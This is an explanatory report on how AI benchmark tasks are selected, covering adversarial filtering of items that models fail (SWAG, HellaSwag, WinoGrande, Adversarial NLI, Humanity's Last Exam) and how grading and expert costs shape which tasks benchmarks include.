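# How AI benchmarks are shaped by selecting tasks that models fail and that are cheap to grade

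## What a benchmark measures and how its tasks are chosen

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks for testing AI systems, with a rule for scoring the responses. Researchers run many systems on the same tasks and compare the scores. The definition in *BetterBench*, by Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, also requires that a research community has adopted the test as its shared way to compare systems. Each question or task is called an item, and the score is usually the percentage of items that a system passes.

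The items in a benchmark usually matter only as a way to measure a broader ability. In *Measuring what Matters*, a review of 445 benchmarks for language models, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) separate the ability that designers want to measure from the task that stands in for it and the metric that turns responses into a number. In GSM8K, a well-known mathematics benchmark, the ability is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is answering grade-school word problems, and the metric is whether the final answer matches the stored one. Using a GSM8K score to judge mathematical reasoning means generalizing from a small sample of problems, and how good that inference is depends on how the problems were chosen.

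Developers use benchmark scores to help decide whether a model is safe to release and with what precautions. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) lists a coding benchmark among the tests the company used to track how far its models could act on their own. Forecasters use scores to predict future capabilities. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), from METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, projects when AI will be able to automate month-long software tasks.

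### A question from draft to score

In 2025, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI released Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level academic questions. In one question, about a small oval bone in the tissue of a hummingbird's tail muscle, the model has to state how many paired tendons the bone supports.

Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) describe in *Humanity's Last Exam* how such a question is written and selected. A specialist, typically a professor, a researcher or someone else with a graduate degree, writes the question, the answer key (the answer the benchmark will treat as correct) and a rationale for it. The answer has to be short, unambiguous and hard to find with a quick web search. Several leading models then try the question, and it goes to reviewers only if the models fail. In the first round, one to three reviewers with graduate degrees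 in the field comment on the question, mainly to help the writer improve it. In the second round, the organisers and reviewers they have trained decide which questions go into the exam.

To score a model, an evaluator sends it the question with instructions to reason first and then state a final answer. The grader, which decides whether a response passes, is another language model, OpenAI's o3-mini. A language model used this way is called a model judge. It compares the final answer with the key and accepts equivalent forms, such as a fraction where the key has a decimal. Nobody rechecks the key at this stage, so if the specialist miscounted the hummingbird's tendons and the reviewers missed the error, a model that counts correctly loses the point.

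### A coding task from draft to score

The coding item comes from real software work. A user of SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics, reported that a function named kernS crashed on the expression (2*x)/(x-1). A contributor fixed the function in a pull request, which is a proposed change to code on the code-sharing site GitHub, and included a test to check that kernS returns the right expression. Neither person was writing for a benchmark. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues collected such bug reports and fixes from 12 Python projects for *SWE-bench* (2023), using each report as the question and the tests that came with the fix to grade the answer.

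A model receives the report and the code from before the repair, and it has to edit the files without seeing the tests. A program then grades the edit by running two groups of tests, as OpenAI explains. The first group failed before the human repair and passed after it, so a pass suggests that the bug is gone. The second group passed both before and after the repair, so it catches edits that break something else. The item counts as solved only if every test in both groups passes.

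SWE-bench checked its items automatically by running the tests with and without the repair. OpenAI later had 93 software developers review the items. Three developers independently rated each item from 0 to 3 on how underspecified the bug report was and how likely the tests were to fail a valid repair. A single rating of 2 or 3 on either scale excluded the item. The kernS item scored 0 on both and went into the resulting 500-item subset, SWE-bench Verified.

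An item from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, shows what the developers were looking for. Someone had reported that a function ignores its "copy" setting. The hidden test passes only if the code gives a deprecation warning with the exact wording that the project's programmers settled on in a discussion the model cannot see, so a sensible repair will almost certainly fail. A grader makes a false reject when it fails a correct response, and a false accept when it passes an inadequate one, such as code that satisfies the tests but that the project's maintainers would send back.

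### Validity, headroom and saturation

Validity is the degree to which a score reflects the ability that the designers set out to measure. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, say that if one system clearly beats another on a benchmark, that should be strong evidence that it is better at the underlying task. They know of no simple test for whether a benchmark meets this condition. Particular failures are easier to spot. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that students take without calculators. Its question writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a benchmark of AIME questions would be a poor guide to how well a model handles larger numbers.

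Headroom is the gap between the best current score and the highest attainable score. That maximum can be below 100%, because a correct answer is marked wrong when the answer key has an error. For most benchmarks, nobody knows the exact maximum.

As headroom runs out, a benchmark saturates: the best models score so high, and so close together, that it no longer separates them. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, turned part of this into a number. They take the score of the best model, s₁, and that of the fifth-best, s₅, and divide the gap by its standard error, SE, which estimates how much the gap would vary by chance:

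R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

saturation index = exp(−R²)

The index is 1 when the two models tie and falls towards 0 as the gap between their scores grows relative to the noise. Of the 60 benchmarks in the study, 29 had an index of 0.7 or more, which the researchers class as high or very high saturation.

That count depends on how the standard error is calculated. To keep a few enormous benchmarks from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues calculate it as if a benchmark with n items had only √n. Suppose a benchmark has 10,000 items, the best model scores 92% and the fifth-best scores 90%. With 100 effective items, the standard error is about 4 percentage points and the index is 0.78, so the benchmark counts as highly saturated. With all 10,000, the standard error is about 0.4 points and the index is nearly zero. When the researchers applied both methods to their own data, the order of the benchmarks stayed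 much the same, but only 18.3% of them stayed in the same one of five saturation bands. The index can also be high when the leading models cluster at a low score, which the researchers prefer to call stagnation.

Saturation on a valid benchmark may simply mean that models can now do the task. But designers who want to keep measuring progress need either more items or harder ones, and Bowman and Dahl show why adding items alone is unattractive. Raising accuracy from 80% to 81% removes one error in twenty, as does raising it from 98% to 98.1%. A few thousand items are enough to detect the first improvement, but detecting the second takes about a hundred times as many.

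So designers look for harder items. SuperGLUE, a 2019 suite of language-understanding tests, left out most of the tasks that researchers submitted because BERT, then a leading language model, already matched or beat a majority vote of crowdworkers on them. By 2021 newer models had effectively saturated the eight it kept, on which BERT had done poorly. Humanity's Last Exam was created because leading models scored above 90% on MMLU, an older exam covering a broad range of academic subjects.

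### Selection by difficulty and selection by cost

Two filters stand between the tasks that people might want AI to do and the items that end up in a benchmark.

The strict form of selection by difficulty is adversarial selection, in which designers run one or more existing models on candidate items and keep those the models fail. The hummingbird question went through such a filter, but the SymPy bug did not. Models may fail an item because it requires knowledge of obscure anatomy or because its answer key is wrong, and the failure alone does not show which. Bercovich (2026) says in *Good Benchmarks* that tasks should be correct, solvable and "hard for interesting reasons", drawing on the review of hundreds of tasks for Terminal Bench, a benchmark for AI agents.

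Designers select tasks partly by cost, keeping those they can afford to produce and grade. Human labelling, which means paying people to write or check answer keys and grade responses, is expensive when it requires experts. Automatically checkable tasks, which a program can mark right or wrong, are cheaper. METR's *Research Update* (2025) attributes their appeal to tests that are reusable, run quickly and need no human review. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a benchmark that experts both write and grade as "resource-intensive" but increasingly necessary.

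Benchmark designers tend to choose tasks that are easy to grade. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 81.3% of benchmarks scored at least some responses by exact matching against a key, while 13.0% used any human ratings and 1.8% used only human ratings.

Much of this filtering happens before anyone considers whether a task is worth testing. *SWE-bench* began with about 90,000 pull requests and ended with 2,294 items. It excluded any fix that came without changes to the project's tests, however instructive the bug. *SWE-rebench V2* (2026) applied similar filtering to 29.5 million pull requests, and the first large cut again came from requiring tests.

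Some benchmarks outside ordinary programming also exclude work that is hard to set up or grade. *NatureBench* (2026) turns published scientific papers into tasks for coding agents. When its designers left out a line of research, it was usually because they could not reduce it to structured data or score it with a program. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), which tests agents on long computer tasks, under-represents some occupations because their workflows are harder to recreate, host and evaluate reliably. *Humanity's Last Exam* bans open-ended questions.

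### Which way each selection should bend the scores

The two filters are usually suspected of biasing results in opposite directions, though these suspicions are hypotheses. In a benchmark that applies both filters, such as Humanity's Last Exam, the errors won't necessarily cancel.

Selecting tasks that models fail should make models look weaker than they are at the broader task. Suppose a model can answer nine in ten of the anatomy questions that students ask, and a designer builds an exam from the remaining tenth. The model would score zero, which is accurate for the exam but badly misleading about its ability to answer anatomy questions in general. Phan and colleagues grant that the low scores on their exam are "partially by design". Bowman and Dahl add that this filtering can remove whole skills from a benchmark if the model used to filter the tasks has already mastered them.

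Kwa and colleagues at METR wrote in 2025 that benchmarks are "often adversarially selected for tasks that current models struggle with compared to ...", which biases the comparison with human performance. They gave two examples: Humanity's Last Exam and HellaSwag, a 2019 test in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of a short passage. In both cases, the designers used the best language models available at the time to filter the problems. This selection lowers human scores less than model scores, because the problems were not chosen based on human mistakes. The size of the difference depends on how much people and models find the same problems hard.

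The hypothesis is best supported for the models used to filter the items. A model released a year later may fail on quite different items.

Choosing benchmark tasks that are easy to grade should make models look more useful than they are, for a reason that METR offers as a hypothesis. Developers train models with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a method in which a program scores the model's attempts and training reinforces the ones that score well. This should make models better at tasks a program can score, which are also the tasks that most benchmarks contain. But programs can't score much of the work that people give AI. METR's example is documentation, whose quality no simple test can measure.

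Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* that once designers have specified a task precisely enough for a benchmark, developers can optimise for it. Readers of the scores can then mistake an easily computed metric for a measure of real usefulness without evidence that it is one, which *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) calls "proxy displacement".

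Benchmarks can also understate what models can do. Kapoor and colleagues note that an agent able to do a job may still fail the benchmark version of it because it runs into a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to block automated visitors, or a limit on how many requests it can send. Automatic tests can also be too strict. Almost any model that repairs the function sensibly fails the scikit-learn item, because the test requires wording that the task doesn't state. Whether cheap grading overstates models' ability on balance therefore depends on whether it accepts more wrong answers than it rejects right ones, and on how much better models do at checkable tasks than at the rest.

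## How designers find tasks that models fail

A designer who keeps only the items that models fail has to decide which models to test, when to test them and how many have to fail. Papers that introduce benchmarks usually describe these decisions. The papers are good evidence of what the designers did, but weaker evidence that the items they kept measure an ability better than the discarded ones would have.

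An adversary model is a model that designers use to select items, keeping those it fails. Some designers test a pool of finished items on one. Others let people try questions on a live model as they write them, test each question when it is submitted, or drop questions that most of a group of models can answer.

### Filtering finished items

*SWAG* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018) introduced a method called adversarial filtering. The benchmark tests commonsense knowledge of everyday events. A model reads a video caption, such as one about a woman sitting down at a piano, and picks the most likely of four continuations. One is the real next caption, and the other three come from 1,023 candidates that a language model wrote for each caption.

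The filter was meant to select wrong endings that could not be spotted by style alone. In each round, the researchers split the data at random, trained a group of four simple classifiers on 80% of it to recognise real endings from features such as length and word choice, and tested them on the rest. Where a machine-written ending was easy to spot, the program replaced it with one that the classifiers mistook for real. Over many rounds, the classifiers' accuracy fell from about 60% to nearly chance. Crowdworkers then checked the results. On the finished benchmark, people scored 88% and the best models of the time scored below 60%.

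The newer BERT soon scored over 86%. *HellaSwag* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) reports that BERT still scored 74.8% when it was given only the four endings, without the caption, and 60.4% when the words of each ending were also shuffled. BERT could often pick out the real ending without knowing what it followed. The filter had removed the clues that its four simple classifiers could use, but BERT could use others that remained.

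So the researchers rebuilt the test with BERT as the adversary model. With the old wrong endings, filtering never pushed BERT's accuracy much below 75%, because too many of the endings sounded machine-written. When the researchers switched to endings generated by GPT, an early OpenAI language model, BERT's accuracy fell below 30%. They also added passages from WikiHow, a website of how-to articles. On the finished test, HellaSwag, BERT scored 47.3% and people scored 95.6%.

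HellaSwag's 95.6% human score also partly reflects selection. On the video captions, people at first scored only 60% because some of the "wrong" endings were plausible. Crowdworkers flagged those endings, the researchers replaced them, and the final set kept the contexts on which workers agreed most. The 95.6% is also based on a majority vote of five people. HellaSwag therefore selected for both model failure and human agreement, and each choice widens the gap between the model and human scores.

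### How AFLite works

SWAG's filter needs many spare wrong answers, and it retrains its adversary every round, which takes a lot of compute with a large model. AFLite, short for lightweight adversarial filtering, avoids both problems by deleting whole items. *WinoGrande* (Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019) introduced it for a test of commonsense reasoning in which a model decides which of two nouns fits a sentence.

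Crowdworkers wrote the sentences in nearly identical pairs, called twins. In one pair, Robert wakes up at nine and Samuel at six, so he has less time to get ready for school. Changing "less" to "more" switches the answer from Robert to Samuel. The workers wrote 77,000 questions, and 53,000 passed a check by three other people. AFLite then worked as follows:

1. The researchers trained RoBERTa, a stronger relative of BERT, on 6,000 of the questions and threw those questions away. RoBERTa converted each of the remaining 47,000 into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text.
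2. They picked 10,000 questions at random, trained a linear classifier to predict the answers from the embeddings, and had it predict the answers to all the other questions. They repeated this 64 times with new random splits.
3. They gave each question a predictability score, counting only predictions by classifiers that had not trained on it:

   predictability score = correct predictions / all predictions

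4. They deleted the 500 questions with the highest scores, as long as those scores were at least 0.75, and went back to step 2. They stopped when fewer than 500 questions reached the threshold or when too few were left to train on.

In the first round, each question receives about 50 predictions, and its score is the fraction that are correct. AFLite may delete a question with 45 correct predictions, which scores 0.9, but keeps one with 30, which scores 0.6. At the end, 12,282 questions remained.

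The adversary here is much weaker than RoBERTa. A linear classifier only adds up weighted numbers, so if it can reliably predict an answer, the wording probably contains a clue to it. For example, AFLite deleted a sentence about a monkey who loves the balls but ignores the blocks because he finds them exciting. A classifier can match the positive word "exciting" with the balls the monkey loves, without knowing how monkeys or toys behave.

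Sakaguchi and colleagues checked the result by measuring how much the distribution of embeddings differed between the two possible answers. AFLite reduced the difference from 2.53 to 0.12, while deleting questions at random reduced it only to 2.51. This mostly confirms that the algorithm worked as intended, since it had used the same embeddings to choose which questions to delete.

*Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2020) offers a stronger test. It applied AFLite to SNLI, a benchmark in which models judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. RoBERTa trained on the filtered data did better on parts of HANS, a separate test for models that rely on overlapping words. In one category its score rose from 28.2% to 46.3%. This is good evidence that RoBERTa had learned a shortcut from at least some of the deleted items,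 though results on other outside tests were mixed.

A stricter version of the filter cut RoBERTa's SNLI score from 92.6% to 62.6%. Training it on a random sample of the same size gave 88.3%, so the loss of data explains only a small part of the drop. But human accuracy also fell, from 88.1% to 77.8%. Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that the filter may remove items that are just easy. The predictability score doesn't distinguish items that are predictable because of careless wording from items whose answer is obvious to anyone who understands the sentence.

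The size of the drop also depended on which model supplied the embeddings for filtering. When the researchers filtered SNLI with embeddings from an older, weaker model, RoBERTa's accuracy still dropped to 78.9%, but it dropped furthest when they used RoBERTa's own embeddings.

AFLite can also damage a test's design. The twin sentences were there to stop models from succeeding by word association, but AFLite scores each sentence separately, so it may delete one twin and keep the other. Sakaguchi and colleagues say about a third of the remaining questions had lost their twin. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) puts the share at slightly more than half and adds that many of the remaining sentences don't meet the original criteria for this kind of puzzle.

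### Writing questions against a live model

Filtering is limited to tasks that people have already written. If writers can see a model's answers, they can look for its weaknesses and write tasks that exploit them.

In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) used this approach for the same task as SNLI. A crowdworker received a passage and a label, such as "definitely incorrect", and wrote a statement that fit the label. The model then classified the statement, and the worker saw how much probability it gave each label. If the model was right, the worker tried again, up to five times in the first round and ten times in later rounds. If it was wrong, the worker explained why it might have failed, and two other people checked the label, with a third settling disagreements. The test set contains only statements that the model misclassified and whose labels these checkers confirmed.

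In one successful attempt, the passage mentioned the assassination of a Mexican journalist, and the worker wrote that another person had "laid waste to" him. The model did not classify this statement as following from the passage. The worker guessed that the model hadn't learned the phrase.

After each round, the researchers trained stronger models on the new data and repeated the process. From the second round on, they picked one of several versions of RoBERTa at random each time, so that writers couldn't rely on the quirks of a single model. Finding errors became harder between the first and second rounds, as confirmed model errors fell from 18.3% to 8.1% of all examples and the average time needed to find one rose from 199 to 355 seconds.

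BERT, the adversary in the first round, scored 0% on that round's test, which consisted entirely of its own mistakes. The RoBERTa adversaries scored around 20% on theirs, below the 33% expected from random guessing. Scores below chance result from this selection, so they understate the models' ability and are a very poor measure of it. RoBERTa, which had no part in the first round, scored 47.6% on that round's test after training on the same two standard datasets as BERT.

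In *Beat the AI*, Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) gave writers the same task against three different models. The writer read a passage, asked a question about it and highlighted the answer. The model won if the word overlap between its answer and the writer's, measured by F1 score, was above 40%. If the writer highlighted "New York" and the model answered "New York City", the score was 80%, so the writer had to try again. The researchers collected 12,000 questions with each model. They then gave the validation and test questions to three other people and dropped any question that none of them answered correctly.

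| Adversary model | How often writers beat it | Questions that other people could answer | Human F1 on the final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF (weakest) | 59.4% | 88.0% | 78.5 |
| BERT | 47.1% | 85.4% | 76.9 |
| RoBERTa (strongest) | 44.0% | 82.6% | 73.7 |

Questions written against stronger adversaries were harder for people too. Fewer were about when something happened, fewer reused the passage's wording, and more required the reader to combine several facts. A benchmark written against RoBERTa is therefore harder than one written against BiDAF and tests a somewhat different skill. Bartolo and colleagues point out that a stronger adversary also makes it difficult to tell a hard question from a bad one. Their human check probably removed some valid questions along with the bad ones.

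### The entrance test for Humanity's Last Exam

Before a writer could submit a question to Humanity's Last Exam, Phan and colleagues tested it on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, all leading models in 2024. They also tested text-only questions on o1-mini and o1-preview, which could not process images. GPT-4o then graded the answers by comparing them with the answer key.

A question with a short exact answer passed only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could still pass if one model got it right, since that model might have guessed. Suppose six models know nothing about a question and guess independently among five options. The chance that all six are wrong is 0.8⁶, or 26%, so requiring six failures would reject most such questions. Allowing one correct answer lets 66% of them through.

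The paper also gives a different version of the multiple-choice rule, which requires the models to do worse on average than random guessing. A question can fail this version and pass the other. For example, if one of four models correctly answers an image question with five options, the average is 25%, which is above the 20% expected from guessing. The *Nature* article on the exam, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), repeats both versions.

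When a model reached the right answer through bad reasoning, the organisers also encouraged the writer to change the question, for example by altering the number of options. Prizes from a $500,000 pool and an offer of co-authorship gave writers a reason to keep trying.

The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions that the models failed went on to human reviewers. Scale AI describes the 70,000 as trial questions, but some attempts may be versions of the same question. Reviewers cut the 13,000 to 6,000 candidates, according to the *Nature* article, and the first public release had 3,000 questions. The final public set has 2,500, and the organisers keep a private set to check whether developers have overfitted to the public one.

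Reviewers in the first round scored questions from 0 to 5. They gave a zero to any question that broke the rules, including questions about what is ethical. Questions normally had to be at graduate level, but the instructions allowed easier ones if the model had failed them. Reviewers also had to confirm that the model was wrong, because the automatic comparison sometimes rejected a correct answer. They did not have to verify the writer's answer if that would take more than five minutes.

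The second round used a scale from 0 to 6, with a separate category for easy questions that models got wrong and for questions that were difficult only because the models had no calculator or couldn't run code. Phan and colleagues wrote, "Questions which merely stump models are not necessarily high quality".

After the release, the organisers asked the public to report errors. They also used models to find questions whose answers were too easy to look up. If a model failed a question on its own but answered it correctly with a search tool, someone checked the question by hand and removed it if the answer was easy to find.

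GPT-4o scored 2.7% and o1 scored 8.0% on the finished exam, even though both had been used to screen its questions. Models can answer the same question differently on different runs, and some multiple-choice questions had been accepted even though one model answered them correctly. The organisers left these questions in, and they caution against reading much into small gains near zero.

### Filtering by a panel of models

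A panel filter drops questions that at least a set number of models in a group answer correctly. Humanity's Last Exam set that number at one for exact-answer questions. *MMLU-Pro* (2024), a harder version of MMLU, removed original MMLU questions that at least five of eight models answered correctly.

MMLU-Pro is also harder than MMLU because it has more college-level problems and ten answer options instead of four, which lowers the score for random guessing from 25% to 10%. The panel is therefore responsible for only part of a low score on MMLU-Pro.

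BigCodeBench-Hard is a 148-task subset of BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 Python programming tasks. *Artificial or Just Artful?* (2025), which tested models on the subset, says the subset leaves out easy problems that models already solve reliably. One small coding model, Seed-Coder-8B-Instruct, solved 53.3% of the full set but only 26.4% of the hard one, according to *Seed-Coder* (2025). Developers can quote either figure as a BigCodeBench result.

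Designers were still selecting tasks that models fail in late 2026. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a coding benchmark, leading models solve about 99% of the 642 tasks, and the best system, Anthropic's Opus 5 running in Claude Code, fails four. The designers used model failures and another round of expert audits to choose 51 tasks for a "Hard" split. Scores on this split range from 52.9% to 98.0%.

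On these 51 tasks, OpenAI's Astra solves 46 and Google's Gemini solves 30, although the two are tied on the other 591. This pattern may partly reflect how the tasks were selected. If the two models' own failures helped decide which tasks were hard, those failures will be concentrated in the Hard split, leaving little difference between the models on the other tasks. The time limit also matters, since 13 of Gemini's runs failed after reaching the 50-minute cutoff.

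This filter has an advantage over the entrance test for Humanity's Last Exam because at least one leading model solved each task, which is good evidence that the tasks are solvable. When a question gets in because every model failed it, only the writer and the reviewers can establish that it is solvable. Despite this advantage, the Hard split couldn't separate the top four systems. The designers say separating them would take harder tasks than the public set contains.

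Designers can also have a language model search for hard questions. They specify the criteria for a good benchmark, and the model proposes datasets, tests them on other models and revises its proposals. In one version, for mathematics, general knowledge and multilingual skills, the questions have to cover something of practical importance, existing models have to score low, their scores have to be spread out, and the results have to differ from those of existing benchmarks. These requirements can conflict, because questions so hard that every model scores zero don't distinguish between the models.

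### Why designers want low scores

The usual argument for choosing tasks that models fail is that they leave room for improvement. Wei says in *Successful language model evals* that a benchmark must not saturate too quickly if it is to last. He gives the example of GLUE and its successor SuperGLUE, which people stopped using once researchers could no longer show big gains on them. Nie and colleagues observed that benchmarks were saturating faster over time. Models took around 15 years to approach human performance on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and about seven to pass it on the image benchmark ImageNet. GLUE needed a replacement soon after BERT appeared.

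Low scores may also direct research towards things that models can't do. Konwinski (2024), in *ai benchmarks should be like unit tests*, compares a good benchmark, which models should fail at first, to a test that programmers write before the code that will pass it. At the time, the best system on SWE-bench solved 12.5% of the tasks, and he wanted similar benchmarks in fields such as healthcare and finance.

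Designers often hear that launch scores should be as low as possible. In *What does your benchmark actually measure?*, the blogger shash42 traces one statement of this advice to Ofir Press, a co-creator of SWE-bench, and argues against it. Developers will find the simplest way to raise their scores once a benchmark is public, shash42 argues, so a designer should begin by thinking of every way someone could do that. A low launch score shows that there is room to improve, but not what an improvement would mean. SWAG's launch scores were low, for example, but BERT could raise them using clues in the style of the endings.

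One response is to rebuild the benchmark whenever models catch up. Zellers and colleagues proposed this for HellaSwag and suggested that a task is solved only when designers can no longer make a new version that models fail. This standard is very demanding because a model that solves 99% of tasks still fails some, and a designer with a big enough pool can collect those failures into another hard test.

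A more practical argument is that screening questions with models saves expert time. Humanity's Last Exam, which relied on reviewers with graduate degrees, used models to filter out roughly four in five attempted questions before a person had to read them. The organisers expected each review to take three to five minutes. At two four-minute reviews per question, the remaining 13,000 questions would take about 1,700 hours to review, compared with more than 9,000 hours for all 70,000.

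But experts never see the questions that models answer correctly, so this kind of filter can't show how many of those questions were good tests of expert knowledge. Questions with wrong answer keys are also likely to be overrepresented among those the experts do see. Organisers benefit most from the time saved on easy questions if they spend some of it checking the hard ones.

### Difficulty without an adversary model

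A benchmark can be hard even if its designers don't remove the tasks that models can solve. SWE-bench kept the bugs that models could fix, and models still scored very low on it at first.

The designers of GPQA (Google-Proof Q&A) measured difficulty by testing people. Experts in biology, physics and chemistry wrote the benchmark's 448 multiple-choice questions, and skilled people from outside the field tried to answer them. *AI Benchmarks and Datasets for LLM Evaluation* (2024) reports that these non-experts had plenty of resources and motivation but scored only 34%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The designers estimated from the experts' assessments that 74% of the questions had an objective answer.

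Testing questions on people avoids tailoring the benchmark to one model's mistakes, but it doesn't guarantee that models will fail the questions. A physicist may be unable to answer a biology question even after a long search, while a model can answer it because the relevant fact was in its training data.

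## What tasks and grading cost, and which tasks that favours

Testing questions on people, as GPQA's designers did, costs far more than testing them on a model. A simple formula shows where a benchmark's budget goes. Let N be the number of items the designers keep, s the share of drafts that survive selection, and K the number of models that take the finished test once each:

total cost = (N / s) × write + N × check + K × N × grade

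Here "write" is the cost of one draft, "check" the cost of checking one item, and "grade" the cost of grading one response.

Suppose a designer wants 500 items and one draft in five survives, so the designer needs 2,500 drafts. A draft costs $50 and a check costs $100. The test will be given to 40 models, which will produce 20,000 responses. The first two rows below compare paying a person $50 to grade each response with paying 5 cents for a machine to do it.

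| Drafts that survive | Grader | Drafting | Checking | Grading | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | Person | $125,000 | $50,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,175,000 |
| 1 in 5 | Machine | $125,000 | $50,000 | $1,000 | $176,000 |
| 1 in 50 | Machine | $1,250,000 | $50,000 | $1,000 | $1,301,000 |

With human graders, most of the spending comes after the benchmark is finished. Grading seven models costs as much as writing and checking all the items. With machine grading, the same amount would cover seven thousand models.

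Once grading is cheap, rejected drafts become the main expense. The last row assumes that models improve until they fail only one draft in fifty. The designer then needs 25,000 drafts, and drafting costs ten times as much for a benchmark of the same size.

Real projects often cost more than the formula implies. The formula includes the cost of checking only the items that designers keep, but the reviewers of Humanity's Last Exam received about 13,000 questions for a public set of 2,500. It also assumes one run per model, whereas Kwa and colleagues ran each AI agent about eight times on each task. Eight runs would raise the human grading bill in the example to $8 million. The formula omits the computing cost of running the models.

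### What designers have paid for questions

Questions that need no expertise can be very cheap. For *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Difficult?* (2022), researchers paid crowdworkers $2 to write a question and another $1 if a model answered it incorrectly. Five other workers then answered it for 40 cents each, so a question that the model got wrong cost about $5, plus bonuses for workers who answered accurately.

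GPQA cost about $120,000, not counting the salary of the researcher who led it. Its experts earned almost $100 an hour on average. For a typical question, the designers budgeted half an hour for writing, 15 minutes for each of two experts in the field to check it, and 20 minutes for each of three people from other fields to attempt it. That makes two hours of work, or about $200 a question. Half of that time was for the outsiders, whose failures show that a question is hard but not that its answer key is right. Many of them worked longer than budgeted, partly because the designers offered large bonuses for correct answers.

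Humanity's Last Exam paid prizes instead of wages. Phan and colleagues split the $500,000 pool into $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. This also averages $200 per question across the 2,500 public questions, but most of them won no money. At the example's $50 a draft, the 70,000 logged attempts could have cost up to $3.5 million. Writers bore most of the cost of failed attempts because they were rewarded with prizes and co-authorship.

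*ELAIPBench* (2025), which tests whether models understand AI research papers, did something similar on a small scale. Writers received a base payment of 30 yuan (about $4) per question and had to revise a question if any of three models answered it correctly. The whole project cost about 50,000 yuan ($7,000).

Research mathematics is much more expensive. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) describes hundreds of original problems that Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies AI progress, built with more than 60 mathematicians. A specialist typically needs hours or days to solve one. Two Epoch AI job adverts indicate the pay for such work. *Question Writer, Math Benchmark (Contractor)* offered full-time writers $2,000 a month plus bonuses that started at $300 a question. *Senior Mathematician, AI Benchmarking* offered $200,000 a year for an estimated seven months, or about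 $117,000 in total.

In 2025, Epoch AI added a harder tier and promised $7,500 for each problem that OpenAI's o4-mini could not solve. According to Scientific American's *At Secret Math Meeting, Researchers Struggle to Outsmart AI*, 30 leading mathematicians met in Berkeley for a weekend to write the last of these problems. One of them, Ken Ono, posed a number theory question that he considered a good PhD-level problem, and o4-mini solved it in about ten minutes. The group found ten problems that the model could not solve. At the promised rate, those ten cost $75,000, and they took an average of six days of a mathematician's time each.

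Companies also buy tasks from specialist suppliers. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI labs and at startups that build tasks, usually with automatic graders, for training AI agents. Prices mostly ranged from $200 to $2,000 a task, and a few complex software tasks reached $20,000. The simulated workplace around a task can cost more than the task itself. A copy of an ordinary website costs about $20,000, while one interviewee mentioned $300,000 for a good replica of a product like Slack. One simulated workplace can support hundreds of tasks, so a designer who has bought one has a strong reason to set many tasks in it.

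People who build tasks disagree about whether experts are hard to find. One startup founder told Barber and Denain that finding them is fairly easy, but that managing them and controlling quality are hard. GPQA's designers had trouble recruiting, because people with deep expertise usually have good jobs and don't need extra income. The founder was selling to companies with much larger budgets than GPQA's, which may explain part of the difference.

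### The price of a human comparison

Benchmark developers who compare models with people also have to pay people to attempt the tasks. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 human attempts, totalling 2,529 hours, to estimate how long software tasks take. One of the paper's authors put the cost of these attempts at over $150,000, in a comment on *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*. That is about $60 an hour, and it excludes what METR spent on creating the tasks and on software for recording the attempts.

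People succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts at the longer tasks, and METR mostly used only the successes to estimate a task's length. The author explained that the team made as few tasks as it could while keeping the error bars acceptable. The final set had 170 tasks, and for 21 of them METR had to rely on researchers' estimates of how long people would take.

The expense also influenced what the tasks were like. In real work, one mistake can ruin hours of effort, but Kwa and colleagues say very few of their tasks are like this, partly because it would have made human attempts more expensive. METR would still have to pay someone who made a fatal mistake in the seventh hour, but would get no completion time from the attempt.

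Longer tasks raise the cost. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes even an expanded version of the task set as nearly saturated and calls for much longer tasks. At $60 an hour, an eight-hour attempt costs $480, and an attempt at a month-long task, which METR counts as 167 working hours, would cost about $10,000.

A contest can be cheaper. Participants in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath competition* spent four and a half hours on problems from the benchmark for a guaranteed $150 each and a chance at part of a $10,000 prize pool. Contests work for problems that people enjoy and can attempt in an afternoon, but it is harder to imagine one for a month of software maintenance.

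### Paying for the key and paying for the grading

Designers pay for an answer key once, but they pay for grading every time a model takes the test. Automation can reduce either cost.

Some designers now produce the answer key automatically. *LINEAGE* (2026), a benchmark about how AI papers build on earlier work, needed labels for more than 110,000 papers. Its designers estimate that people would have taken 6,300 to 20,900 hours to label them, at a cost of $63,200 to $208,500. Their automatic system did the work for less than $700. The estimate for human labelling assumes $10 an hour, so the cost would be almost ten times as high at GPQA's rates.

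Labels for AI agents show a similar gap in cost. *MAADBench* (2026), which tests methods for spotting faults in groups of agents, estimates that human labelling in two earlier benchmarks cost about $9 and $38 per trace (the record of what the agents did in one run). Labels that a test environment produces automatically cost almost nothing once someone has built the environment.

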